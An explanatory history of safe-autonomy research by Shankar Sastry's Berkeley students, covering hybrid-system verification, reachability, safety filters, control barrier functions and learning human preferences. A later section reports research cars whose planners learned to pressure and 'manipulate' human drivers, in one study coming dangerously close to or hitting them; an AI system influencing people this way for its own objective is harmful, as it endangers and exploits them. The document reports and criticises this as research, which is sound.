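# Shankar Sastry's students and the spread of safe-autonomy research from Berkeley

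## Shankar Sastry, his students and the problem of safe autonomy

S. Shankar Sastry is a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. Control theory is the mathematics of making a system, such as an aircraft or a robot arm, behave as its designer intends. Several people who studied with Sastry, or worked closely with him as doctoral students, now lead research on safe autonomy, the study of machines that act on their own while provably or measurably avoiding specified harms. They include John Lygeros, Claire Tomlin, George Pappas, Aaron Ames, Lillian Ratliff, Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac.

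Sastry earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1981 and joined the faculty there in 1983, after a post at MIT. He once directed CITRIS, a University of California research centre. According to its profile of him, *S. Shankar Sastry*, he also chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, headed the Information Technology Office at DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) and was dean of engineering from 2008 to 2018. CITRIS credits him with more than 650 co-written papers and over 65 doctoral students.

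Sastry's dissertation, listed in the online genealogy Academic Tree as *Jump Behavior of Circuits and Systems*, dealt with circuits whose state changes abruptly. He then worked on nonlinear control, where doubling the input need not double the effect, and on adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings as it gathers data about the system it controls. He later turned to robotics, and his textbook with Richard Murray and Zexiang Li, *A Mathematical Introduction to Robotic Manipulation*, came out in 1994.

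By then his group had taken up hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Godbole, Lygeros and Sastry (1995), in *Hierarchical Hybrid Control*, examined a proposed design for automated highways and concluded that the usual tools for designing and verifying control systems might be inadequate for hybrid systems with layered controllers. A controller can work well in each mode and still go wrong because of how it switches between them. Ames and Moeller (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory*, still attribute this difficulty to the interplay of the discrete and continuous parts.

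### The shared problem

When a machine's surroundings and the people in them are unpredictable, one way to guarantee that it avoids harm is to plan for the worst. In his 1996 dissertation, *Hierarchical, Hybrid Control Of Large Scale Systems*, Lygeros used ideas from game theory to produce controllers. In such a game, the controller is one player, and the opponent is everything it cannot control, such as wind or another vehicle. If the engineer has accounted for every move the opponent could make, a controller that wins against all of them is safe whatever happens.

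People fit badly into that scheme. Sadigh (2017) wrote in her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, "Humans are not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided." She treats them as roughly rational agents with their own strategies, who react to what the machine does. If an autonomous car edges towards the next lane, an attentive driver there may slow down and make room. A car that ignores this reaction will wait for a gap that it could have created by edging over.

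To use such reactions, though, the machine needs a model of the driver, which may be wrong. In a later Berkeley thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) warns that robots that rely too heavily on learned models of people can confidently plan dangerous manoeuvres. For example, a robot car merging into a roundabout is needlessly cautious if it guards against everything another driver could physically do, and it may give up the merge. If it assumes the driver will yield, it can merge but may be hit if the driver does not. Bajcsy's method lets the robot rely on its model while the driver's behaviour fits it, and return to the worst-case calculation when the behaviour stops fitting.

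Most work in this field falls between those two positions. Assuming less about people makes a guarantee stronger but makes the machine less useful.

### A car behind another car

For example, an automated car and the car it follows along a motorway form a hybrid system. The system's *state*, the numbers that describe it at one moment, consists of the gap between the cars and their two speeds. The system is hybrid because these numbers change smoothly while the automated car's controller switches abruptly between cruising and braking.

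A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In this case, the gap must always stay above zero. *Verification* means proving or checking that the system, as modelled, meets its specification.

Whether the follower can meet it depends on where it starts. A car that brakes steadily at rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/2a before it stops. Suppose that both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), that the follower can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and that the car in front might brake at up to 8. The follower then needs 75 metres to stop and the car in front needs 56.25. If the follower reacts at once, it avoids a crash in the worst case only when the gap is more than 18.75 metres. In general, with the front car moving at speed *u* and braking at up to *b*, where *b* is at least as large as *a*, the gap must be positive and must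 exceed

v²/2a − u²/2b.

The states that satisfy this condition make up the *safe set*. From any of them, some choice of control keeps the system out of failure, no matter which allowed disturbances occur. Here, the disturbance is the other driver's braking. Simple algebra is enough to find the safe set for two cars in a line, but researchers need reachability analysis for an aircraft in three dimensions or a car among several others. This analysis computes the states that a system can be driven into and uses them to find the safe set.

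The earlier proof applies only to the car as modelled. If worn tyres cut the follower's braking to 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop and a gap of more than 33.75 metres. A real car following at 20 metres could then crash, even though the proof remains correct for a car with good tyres.

Engineers can also use a safe set to supervise a controller they do not fully trust. A *safety filter* passes the controller's action through unless that action would take the system out of the safe set, in which case the filter changes it as little as possible. The follower's usual controller could be a neural network that nobody has verified. The filter leaves the network's actions unchanged while the gap is comfortable and brakes near the edge of the safe set.

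A car can meet its safety specification without driving the way its passenger wants. Someone who asks to arrive quickly probably does not want to spend an hour 19 metres behind a lorry at motorway speed, even though the specification allows it. Designers often express a machine's aim as a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour that the machine is built to maximise. If the score counts only speed, a car stuck behind slower traffic will tend to stay at the edge of the safe set.

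Value alignment is the task of making a machine pursue what people want, even when they have not stated it exactly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017), which Sastry co-wrote with nine others, treats it as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the function from what the person does. Fisac and colleagues expected progress on robots that understand their users to help with the larger problem of aligning advanced AI.

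### Who supervised whom

Sastry's part in these people's training varied. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral advisers, lists him as the only adviser of John Lygeros and Claire Jennifer Tomlin. Academic Tree also lists Pappas and Ames as his students.

Sastry co-chaired Sadigh's doctoral committee with Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on verification. In her acknowledgements, Sadigh credits Seshia with drawing her into research. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who studies how machines and people interact, also sat on the committee, and Sadigh describes much of her own later doctoral work as a close collaboration with Dragan. Dragan has since taken leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Underline's speaker biography, *Anca Dragan*.

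More researchers shared in Fisac's training. *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (Nash, 2019) introduces him as a doctoral student working with Sastry, Tomlin and Dragan. *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, a page from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), credits Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths with guiding his research on value alignment.

Ratliff received her Berkeley doctorate in 2015 (Ratliff, *Curriculum Vitae*). While she was still a student, Sastry presented joint work with her, Tomlin and others on incentives, security and privacy in large networked systems (*Big Data Meets CPS*, 2014). Ratliff and Sastry continued this line of work in a talk on markets for data (*Beyond FORCES*, 2016). The talks are good evidence that Ratliff and Sastry collaborated, but they do not show who formally supervised her.

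| Person | Doctorate | Supervision | Thesis subject | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Lygeros | 1996 | Sastry alone | Layered control of large hybrid systems | Professor, ETH Zurich |
| Claire Tomlin | 1998 | Sastry alone | Hybrid control of air traffic | Lau Professor and department chair, Berkeley |
| George Pappas | 1998 | Sastry | Hybrid systems | Moore Professor and department chair, University of Pennsylvania |
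| Aaron Ames | 2006 | Sastry | Mathematical theory of hybrid systems | Bren Professor, California Institute of Technology |
| Lillian Ratliff | 2015 | Collaboration with Sastry; formal supervisor unconfirmed | Incentives in large networked systems | Faculty member, University of Washington |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2017 | Seshia and Sastry jointly | Control and verification of robots that interact with people | Associate professor, Stanford |
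| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2019 | Worked with Sastry, Tomlin and Dragan | Safety of robots around people | Assistant professor, Princeton |

Tomlin now runs the department that Sastry once chaired, and CITRIS's page *Claire Tomlin* describes her current work as joining machine learning to control theory. Pappas still develops tools for hybrid systems, according to *George Pappas*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory. Sadigh is on partial leave until May 2027, according to Stanford University's page *Dorsa Sadigh*. Fisac has gone furthest from vehicles. His Princeton page, *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, lists robots and the prevention of harm in open-ended dialogue with AI systems among his research areas.

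Andrea Bajcsy, whose roundabout example appears above, belongs to the next generation. Dragan and Tomlin co-chaired her committee. Sastry was not on it, and her connection to him is through Tomlin.

### What would count as influence

The available academic family trees are too incomplete to show how these ideas spread. Academic Tree lists 35 of Sastry's doctoral students, about half the total CITRIS gives, and omits Lygeros, Ratliff and Fisac. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 13 students for Tomlin, not including Bajcsy, and only two for Lygeros, a long-established professor.

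Even a complete tree of advisers and students would not distinguish between kinds of supervision. Sastry was sole chair of Scobee's committee for *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a thesis about inferring people's aims from their behaviour, and Dragan was a member. Tomlin chaired Fridovich-Keil's committee for *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), and Sastry was an ordinary member. A tree would also omit help from colleagues. Sadigh's acknowledgements thank Ratliff as a mentor, Tomlin for advice, and Fisac for years of conversation in the research group.

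Joint papers are better evidence because they show people working on the same problem at a known date. Sastry published with Ratliff in 2016 on Nash equilibria (combinations of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own), and with Sadigh and Seshia in 2019 on the robustness of autonomous cars. Sadigh, Seshia and Sastry also wrote "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence". Ratliff's publication list at the University of Washington includes a preprint with Sastry from 2023, eight years after she finished her doctorate, on games in which one player commits first.

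Co-authorship does not show who originated an idea. Sastry worked on the value-alignment paper by Fisac and colleagues, for example, but its main ingredients came from outside control theory. Its basic game comes from a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Its model of how people choose goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, and its account of teaching comes from cognitive science.

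Reuse of a method is the strongest evidence of influence, because a reader can check whether the same mathematical object appears in the later work. *Human–AI Safety* (2024) shows the influence of control theory in general, since it extends the safety filter to monitor an AI system while it interacts with a person. Crediting Berkeley in particular would also require showing that the version used in the paper came from there.

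Sastry has also drawn on his former students' later work. The bibliography *S. Shankar Sastry* includes a 2025 paper on when safety filters built from control barrier functions are really safe. A control barrier function is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. Ames did much to develop the method after leaving Berkeley.

Citations help to confirm that a later author knew of earlier work and to date its influence. Citation counts are a poor measure of how much a paper relies on that work, because a passing mention in an introduction counts the same as a theorem on which the whole paper rests. Other possible sources also matter. Computer scientists such as Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger were building their own theory of hybrid systems in the early 1990s, and Henzinger later taught at Berkeley. A paper that uses hybrid systems may therefore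 owe more to them than to Sastry, even if its author trained in his group.

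## From the 1990s: proving that vehicles can avoid collisions

In the 1990s, researchers in California's PATH transport programme hoped to relieve congestion by automating existing motorways instead of building new ones. Cars would drive themselves in groups called platoons. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) describes platoons of up to twenty cars, one or two metres apart, with around fifty metres between platoons. Cars that close together have no room to build up a large difference in speed, so a bump inside a platoon should be mild. A collision between platoons could kill people, so the controllers had to rule it out.

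*A Design Framework for Hierarchical, Hybrid Control* (Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry, 1997) presents a controller for one car following another on such a road. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to avoid hitting the car in front, keep passengers comfortable, and settle quickly at the desired spacing. The controller uses only safe actions to improve comfort, and only actions that are both safe and comfortable to reach the desired spacing quickly.

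Aviation had a similar problem. Forecasters expected US air traffic to grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year, and the industry was considering Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds. In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998) looked for manoeuvres that would keep aircraft apart under Free Flight. They put an imaginary cylinder with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles around each aircraft, so two aircraft at the same height were in conflict if they came within 5 nautical miles of each other. Their method treats the second aircraft as an opponent. They trace this approach to the earlier highway work, so in this case, at least, there is a record of a method passing from one of Sastry's students to others.

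### Why a game

Engineers can test a controller in simulation, but each simulation checks only one trajectory, as Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. If the car in front can brake at any of ten levels in each half second, there are 10²⁰ possible braking sequences over ten seconds. A million simulated runs without a crash would leave nearly all of them untested.

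The Berkeley group planned for the worst case, as Lygeros had in his dissertation. Control theorists already had worst-case methods for outside forces, sensor noise and errors in the model. Lygeros and colleagues extended the idea to the actions of other vehicles. Treating other drivers as opponents means the designer need not predict what they will do, and it does not imply that they want to crash.

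Much of the mathematics was older. Rufus Isaacs had worked out the theory of such games at the Rand Corporation in the early 1950s, with dogfights and missile evasion in mind. In computer science, Alonzo Church had posed a discrete version in 1962 while studying digital circuits. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry credited both men and combined the two approaches in a procedure for hybrid systems, where each player can switch modes as well as steer.

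Sometimes a controller cannot guarantee that its car will avoid a collision whatever the other vehicles do. Lygeros and colleagues suggested that vehicles should then communicate. If the car ahead agrees not to brake beyond some limit, the car behind has a larger safe set, the set of states from which it can always avoid a collision.

### From the game to an equation

The model, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), gives the rate at which the state x changes under the control u and the disturbance d. The designer chooses a margin l(x) that is negative in failure states and non-negative everywhere else. For two cars, the margin can be the gap between them.

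Let V(x, T) be the worst margin the system reaches within T seconds of starting at x, assuming the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. When T = 0, the worst margin is the current one, so V(x, 0) = l(x).

To find V for longer times, add a short interval δ at the start. The state moves by about f(x, u, d)δ, which changes the value by about ∇V · f(x, u, d)δ. Here ∇V is the gradient of V, the list of rates at which V changes with each component of the state. The controller tries to make this change as large as possible, and the disturbance then tries to make it as small as possible. The outcome, per second, is

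H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

Extra time can lower the worst margin but never raise it. Mitchell and colleagues build this in by letting the disturbance freeze the motion whenever it likes, so that a car cannot count as safe by passing through a collision and coming out on the other side. The value therefore changes at the rate H if H is negative and otherwise stays where it is:

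∂V/∂T = min{0, H}.

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and researchers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If V converges as T grows, the safe set is the set of states where its limit is at least zero.

The equation took several attempts to get right. The 2000 version applied the minimum only where V was already zero or negative, which could produce jumps in the solution and make it hard to compute accurately. A later version worked numerically but was unsound for some problems. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the form above gives the correct set and released software to solve it.

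They also had to decide whether the controller or the disturbance moves first. In their game, the disturbance can respond to the controller's present action but not to its future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, so any resulting error makes the unsafe region too large instead of too small. Treating the disturbance as an opponent can be very pessimistic. For example, if the weight of a car's load is unknown but fixed, the calculation lets the opponent change it from moment to moment.

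Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry's procedure for hybrid systems removes every state from which a disturbance can force a failure before the controller can switch to a safe mode. It repeats this until there are no such states left to remove, although for some systems it never finishes. In one of their examples, two aircraft avoid each other by both turning right and flying half a circle. The calculation gives the latest point at which they can start the turn and the smallest turning radius that keeps them far enough apart.

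A vehicle must often reach a target as well as avoid failure, as when an aircraft lands on a runway. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) developed a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi method for systems that must reach a target while staying within limits. By 2017, when the review *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* appeared, researchers were using such tools for both path planning and verification.

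### Two cars at 20 metres per second

Take the earlier pair of cars, now travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a leader that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a follower that can brake at 5. Their stopping distances are 25 and 40 metres, so the gap must be at least 15 metres. (At exactly 15 the cars just touch as the follower stops, which Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry count as safe.)

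For a gap s, follower's speed v and leader's speed w, the settled value is

V = s + w²/16 − v²/10

whenever the follower has the longer stopping distance. This is the gap that remains after both cars have braked as hard as they can. It also satisfies the equation. Under full braking the three terms change at the rates w − v, −w and v, which add up to zero, so V stays constant in the worst case. If the leader brakes less hard, V rises. If the follower does, V falls.

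At a gap of 30 metres V is 15, and a safety filter does not override the follower's usual controller. At 15 metres V is zero, and the filter applies full braking even if the leader is still cruising, because the leader could brake in the next instant. If the leader does not brake, the follower drops back, V rises above zero and the usual controller takes over again.

A real filter has to act earlier because sensors and brakes take time to respond. If the leader brakes fully while the follower continues at 20 metres per second, V falls by 20 metres every second. A half-second delay reduces V by 10 metres, so the filter must act at 25 metres.

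The required gap also depends on which disturbances the designer allows for. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry included bumps inside platoons that change a car's speed by up to 3 metres per second. If the leader suddenly loses that much speed and a bump from behind speeds the follower up by the same amount, the leader stops in about 18 metres and the follower in about 53, so the required gap rises from 15 metres to about 35.

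In this example the worst case is easy to guess, since both cars brake as hard as they can. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry warn against relying on such guesses. If the specification allows gentle collisions between platoons, maximum braking may no longer be the best strategy for either side.

### The cost of a grid

Most systems have no simple formula for V, so a computer has to store its value at points on a grid and update it in small time steps. With 100 points per dimension, a system with three state variables needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion. In 2000, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry needed 75 minutes on a workstation for one pass of the aircraft example, which had about 90,000 grid points. Five years later, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three dimensions interactively, and found four or five slow but feasible. Better hardware helps only to a limited extent,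 because each added dimension requires a hundred times more memory.

One response is abstraction, which replaces a system with a simpler one that is equivalent for the purpose at hand. In the two-car example, only the gap between the positions matters, so the four variables (two positions and two speeds) can be reduced to three, which shrinks the grid from 100 million cells to a million. In *Hierarchically Consistent Control Systems* (1998), Pappas, Gerardo Lafferriere and Sastry studied the general problem of when a planner can use a coarse model and still be sure that the detailed system can carry out the plan. Pappas and Antoine Girard later worked on models that match only approximately, with a known limit on the difference.

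Chen, Herbert and colleagues, including Tomlin and Fisac, apply a similar idea to navigation in *FaSTrack* (2021). In their running example, a planner uses a three-variable model of a car, and a more detailed five-variable model follows the plan. Before the car sets off, the computer solves a game between the two models to find how far the car could stray from its plan, allowing for disturbances such as wind. The planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance, so any plan that avoids the enlarged obstacles is safe for the detailed model. The car can replan as it discovers new obstacles.

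*DeepReach* (2020), by Somil Bansal and Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes in a state and a time and estimates V. Training adjusts the network until its estimates nearly satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at many sampled points. The method can handle larger problems, such as several vehicles considered together instead of in pairs, but it weakens the guarantee, because a small error near V = 0 can cause a dangerous state to be classified as safe. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) reports that its authors knew of no method that could accurately verify the results in high dimensions.

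### Control barrier functions

With control barrier functions, the method Ames helped to develop, there is no need to compute V at all. The designer proposes such a function, h, and then checks an inequality. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the standard definition. For a system without disturbances, h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set (where h ≥ 0), some control u satisfies

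∇h(x) · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the first term is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the set, α(h) is large, so h can fall quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero and h cannot fall at all, so the system stays inside. The filter chooses the control closest to the usual controller's output from those that satisfy the inequality. For many vehicles and robots, finding that control is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve many times a second. Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada set out the approach in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

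In the two-car example, V can serve as h. If α(h) = h and the leader brakes as hard as it can, the inequality requires the follower to brake at 5(1 − V/v) or more. At 20 metres per second, the follower doesn't need to brake at a gap of 35 metres, but it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared at 25 metres and at the full 5 at 15 metres. It therefore slows progressively instead of braking hard at the last moment. Choosing α(h) = 2h would let it close the gap to 25 metres before it had to brake.

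Finding a suitable h can be difficult. Using the gap itself as h does not work in the basic inequality, because braking changes the follower's speed first and the gap only afterwards. Designers handle such delays by also limiting how fast h may change. This remedy matters for the failure Sastry and Tomlin examined in 2025.

### Replacing the worst case with a probability

A vehicle that guards against the hardest possible braking by the one ahead may keep a needlessly long gap. Alessandro Abate, Maria Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry offered an alternative in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008). In their model, time advances in steps, and the present state and control determine how likely each next state is.

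The calculation works backwards from the final step, where the probability of success is 1 for a state that meets the specification and 0 for one that does not. At each earlier step, a failed state gets 0. Any other state gets the average of the probabilities of the states that may follow it, using the control that makes this average highest. The designer can then set a tolerance, such as one failure in a thousand, and keep the states that meet it.

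For example, a follower 12 metres behind the leader is outside the worst-case safe set, but it will crash only if the leader brakes harder than about 7.1 metres per second squared. If that happens in one emergency stop in a thousand, and the follower reacts at once, the gap is safe in 99.9 per cent of such stops. The shorter gap leaves room for more cars, but the designer needs reliable figures for rare events. The growth of the grid also still limits the calculation.

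### When the model is wrong

A worst-case proof holds only for the car as modelled, as the example of worn tyres showed, and only within the assumed limits on the disturbance. A designer could guard against poor grip by assuming that the follower can never brake at more than 2 metres per second squared, but the follower would then have to stay 75 metres behind at 20 metres per second.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to update the limits from data. As the robot moves, a statistical model estimates how far its motion departs from the prediction. The computer uses these estimates to revise the disturbance bounds and the safe set. The filter still intervenes at the edge of the safe set, but it also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in the calculation.

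The team, which included Tomlin, tested the method on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The quadrotor learned to control its flight by trial and error and never crashed, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point with mass. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance during a flight, the quadrotor retreated to safety.

The experiment shows that a crude model can be enough if the bounds cover its errors. The framework still needs assumptions, because the statistical model must predict the disturbance in places the robot has not visited. The guarantee is therefore partly probabilistic, and a sudden change could do harm before it shows up in the data. Work on this problem continues in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which covers safe control with learned models of a robot's surroundings and cites both this framework and the 2016 paper on barrier functions.

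### A filter that keeps its constraint and still fails

A safety filter can also cause trouble when the model is exactly right. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, a paper from August 2025 that Sastry co-wrote, demonstrate this with a system of three variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The specification is that x₁ must never be negative. Without a filter, the researchers' ordinary controller brings the system to rest whether a is −1 or 1. They then add a filter with x₁ as its barrier function. Because u affects x₁ only through x₂, the filter also keeps 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative.

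With a = −1, the filtered system still comes to rest. With a = 1, x₁ stays non-negative as required, but x₃ grows without limit. This is because 3x₁ + x₂ is the sum of the two quantities that the filter keeps non-negative, so it can never push x₃ down. Once x₃ is positive, it grows at least as fast as eᵗ, or more than a hundredfold in five seconds. The ordinary controller could have brought x₃ back by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, but the filter prevents this.

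The same thing happens in their model of a pole balanced on a cart, where the filter holds the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifts away. Mestres and colleagues, working separately in San Diego and Boston, had reported in January 2025 that filters can produce unbounded motion. They also found that a filtered system can circle endlessly or come to rest at the edge of the safe set instead of reaching its goal.

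All of this is consistent with the theorem behind the filter, which guarantees only that x₁ stays non-negative. The problem is that the specification left out x₃. A designer could add a limit on x₃, but would then need a barrier function that respects both limits, and such functions get harder to find as the specification covers more variables.

Choi and colleagues propose checking that the variables outside the constraint can remain stable while the filter is active, and adding a second condition to the filter to keep them stable. This works for the cart when a motor can also turn the pole, and for the three-variable system when a second control acts on x₃. With only one control and a = 1, they advise against using the filter. Their analysis assumes that the controls can be as strong as necessary, but real motors and brakes have limits. They also have not yet found a general way to check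 their condition for nonlinear systems.

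## From the 2010s: modelling people and learning what they want

A car that guards against the worst case can be needlessly cautious, as the roundabout example showed. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues say that treating other cars as moving obstacles is physically safe but makes a car defensive and hard for people to read. Some designers used less pessimistic models, in which other drivers hold their speed or follow one of a few known paths. Sadigh points out in her thesis that these models have a similar weakness, because they predict each driver's path as if nobody else were on the road.

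### Planning through another driver's reactions

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues modelled a human driver using a reward function, a weighted sum of features such as speed, heading, position in the lane and closeness to other cars. To find the weights, they recorded a person driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They assumed that drivers usually choose high-reward actions but sometimes make mistakes, and picked the weights that made the recorded driving most probable.

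In principle, the two cars then play a game in which each tries to influence the other. Solving that game takes too long, and people do not work out equilibria while driving. The researchers simplified it by letting the autonomous car commit first. If the car follows plan p over the next few moments, the driver replies with the actions d that maximise the driver's own reward:

d*(p) = the d that maximises R_driver(p, d).

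The car chooses its plan with that reply in mind:

p* = the p that maximises R_car(p, d*(p)).

Game theorists call this outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then recalculates.

To improve a plan, the computer must know how the driver's reply changes with it. Suppose a driver would like to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the speed s of a car that has just merged in front. If the reward for driving at speed v is −(v − 30)² − 3(v − s)², the best speed is (30 + 3s)/4. When the merging car does 26 metres per second, the driver slows to 27. Each further metre per second that the car loses takes 0.75 off the driver's speed. For whole trajectories, the researchers get the equivalent figure from the second derivatives of the driver's reward:

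∂d*/∂p = −(∂²R_driver/∂d²)⁻¹ (∂²R_driver/∂d∂p).

In the example, the two derivatives are −8 and 6, which again gives 0.75.

Ten licensed drivers tried the method in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the autonomous car's reward covered only ordinary driving. In the other runs, it also included a term for an effect on the person: slowing down, moving to a chosen side, or going first at a junction. The optimisation produced the car's tactics without the researchers programming any. The car merged in front of people to slow them, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at the junction to let them go first.

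All three effects were statistically significant, although people did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The study shows that a rough model of drivers can be good enough to influence them. It tested ten people in a simulator, each meeting one autonomous car, so it cannot show that influencing drivers is safe on a road.

### Misjudging people and manipulating them

The 2016 method uses the same weights for everyone, but a distracted driver may not brake when a car merges in front. Sadigh developed a version that considers two kinds of driver, attentive and distracted, and updates the probability of each as the person reacts. The car also earns reward for reducing its uncertainty. It might edge towards the next lane to see how the driver there reacts, then move back if the driver seems distracted.

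In a second user study, this probing identified drivers' attentiveness better than passive observation did. It also brings the car closer to people who may not be looking. Sadigh reports that during the experiments the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle, and even collided with it, because its ordinary reward function put too little weight on safety.

She also devised a way to search for such failures. It assumes that a person's true reward function differs from the learned one by at most a set amount, and looks for the human actions within that limit that would be worst for the car. Like the work of the 1990s, the method assumes an opponent, but this opponent can only do things that a slightly different driver might want to do.

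A car with an accurate model of human drivers may use it to take advantage of them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, proposes that autonomous cars rearrange the traffic around them so that more vehicles fit on a road. It acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" human drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan co-wrote, warns that planning of this kind was making cars more aggressive. It proposes penalising the car for inconveniencing other drivers. How much this protects them depends on how much of the car's own performance the designer is willing to give up.

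A robot's influence on people can also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) note that a driver who has slowed for several merging cars may start accelerating to keep them out. Their framework models how the robot's behaviour gradually changes the person's strategy. The 2016 method is a special case in which that strategy stays fixed. In tests with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, robots using the framework kept their influence over more than 25 interactions better than those using existing methods. The team, which includes Bajcsy, warns that unregulated influence can harm people, and a robot that can influence them for longer has more opportunity to do so.

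### Asking which of two trajectories is better

Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, which people cannot always give. Few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints, and drivers can show a car how they drive but not how they would like to be driven. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating one.

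The reward of a trajectory is again a weighted sum of features, w · Φ, where Φ lists the feature totals and w the unknown weights. People sometimes pick the trajectory they like less, especially when the two are close. The researchers model this with a logistic choice rule:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. A difference of 2 raises it to 88 per cent, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

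Each answer changes the probability of every possible set of weights. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely at first, and A scores 1 point higher than B under the first and 1 point lower under the second. If the person chooses A, the first candidate's probability rises to 73 per cent. The same choice in a second, equivalent comparison raises it to 88 per cent. The real method does this for a continuous range of weights, which it represents with random samples.

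People will answer only so many questions, so the computer designs each one to be informative. It constructs a traffic scene and two possible trajectories, searching for a pair where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights.

Under the logistic rule, this criterion gives two identical trajectories the highest possible score because they also split the answers evenly, even though comparing them provides no information. In practice, Sadigh's algorithm used a simpler update. It multiplies the probability of w by the smaller of 1 and e^(w·φ), where φ is the feature total of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one. For identical trajectories, φ is zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the question scores zero.

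In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) extend the work on choosing questions. They argue that it is wasteful to learn every weight precisely when different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so they select questions based on the differences that affect behaviour.

In simulations with a known reward function, Sadigh's method came close to the true weights within 200 questions. It did better than choosing questions without optimising them or picking them from a fixed list. The researchers then asked each of a group of real users ten questions, starting from a reference set of weights. Users tended to prefer the resulting driving to versions with altered weights. But most users ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can adapt a car to an individual.

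### The link to human feedback for language models

A month before that paper appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), whose method is based on the same choice rule. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the reward, instead of using weights on hand-written features. A second network learned by trial and error to maximize that predicted reward.

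With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written a reward function for them.

Christiano and colleagues' method could handle much more complicated behaviour than that of Sadigh's group, but it chose questions more crudely. They trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted chance that a person chooses the better clip never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the difference in reward.

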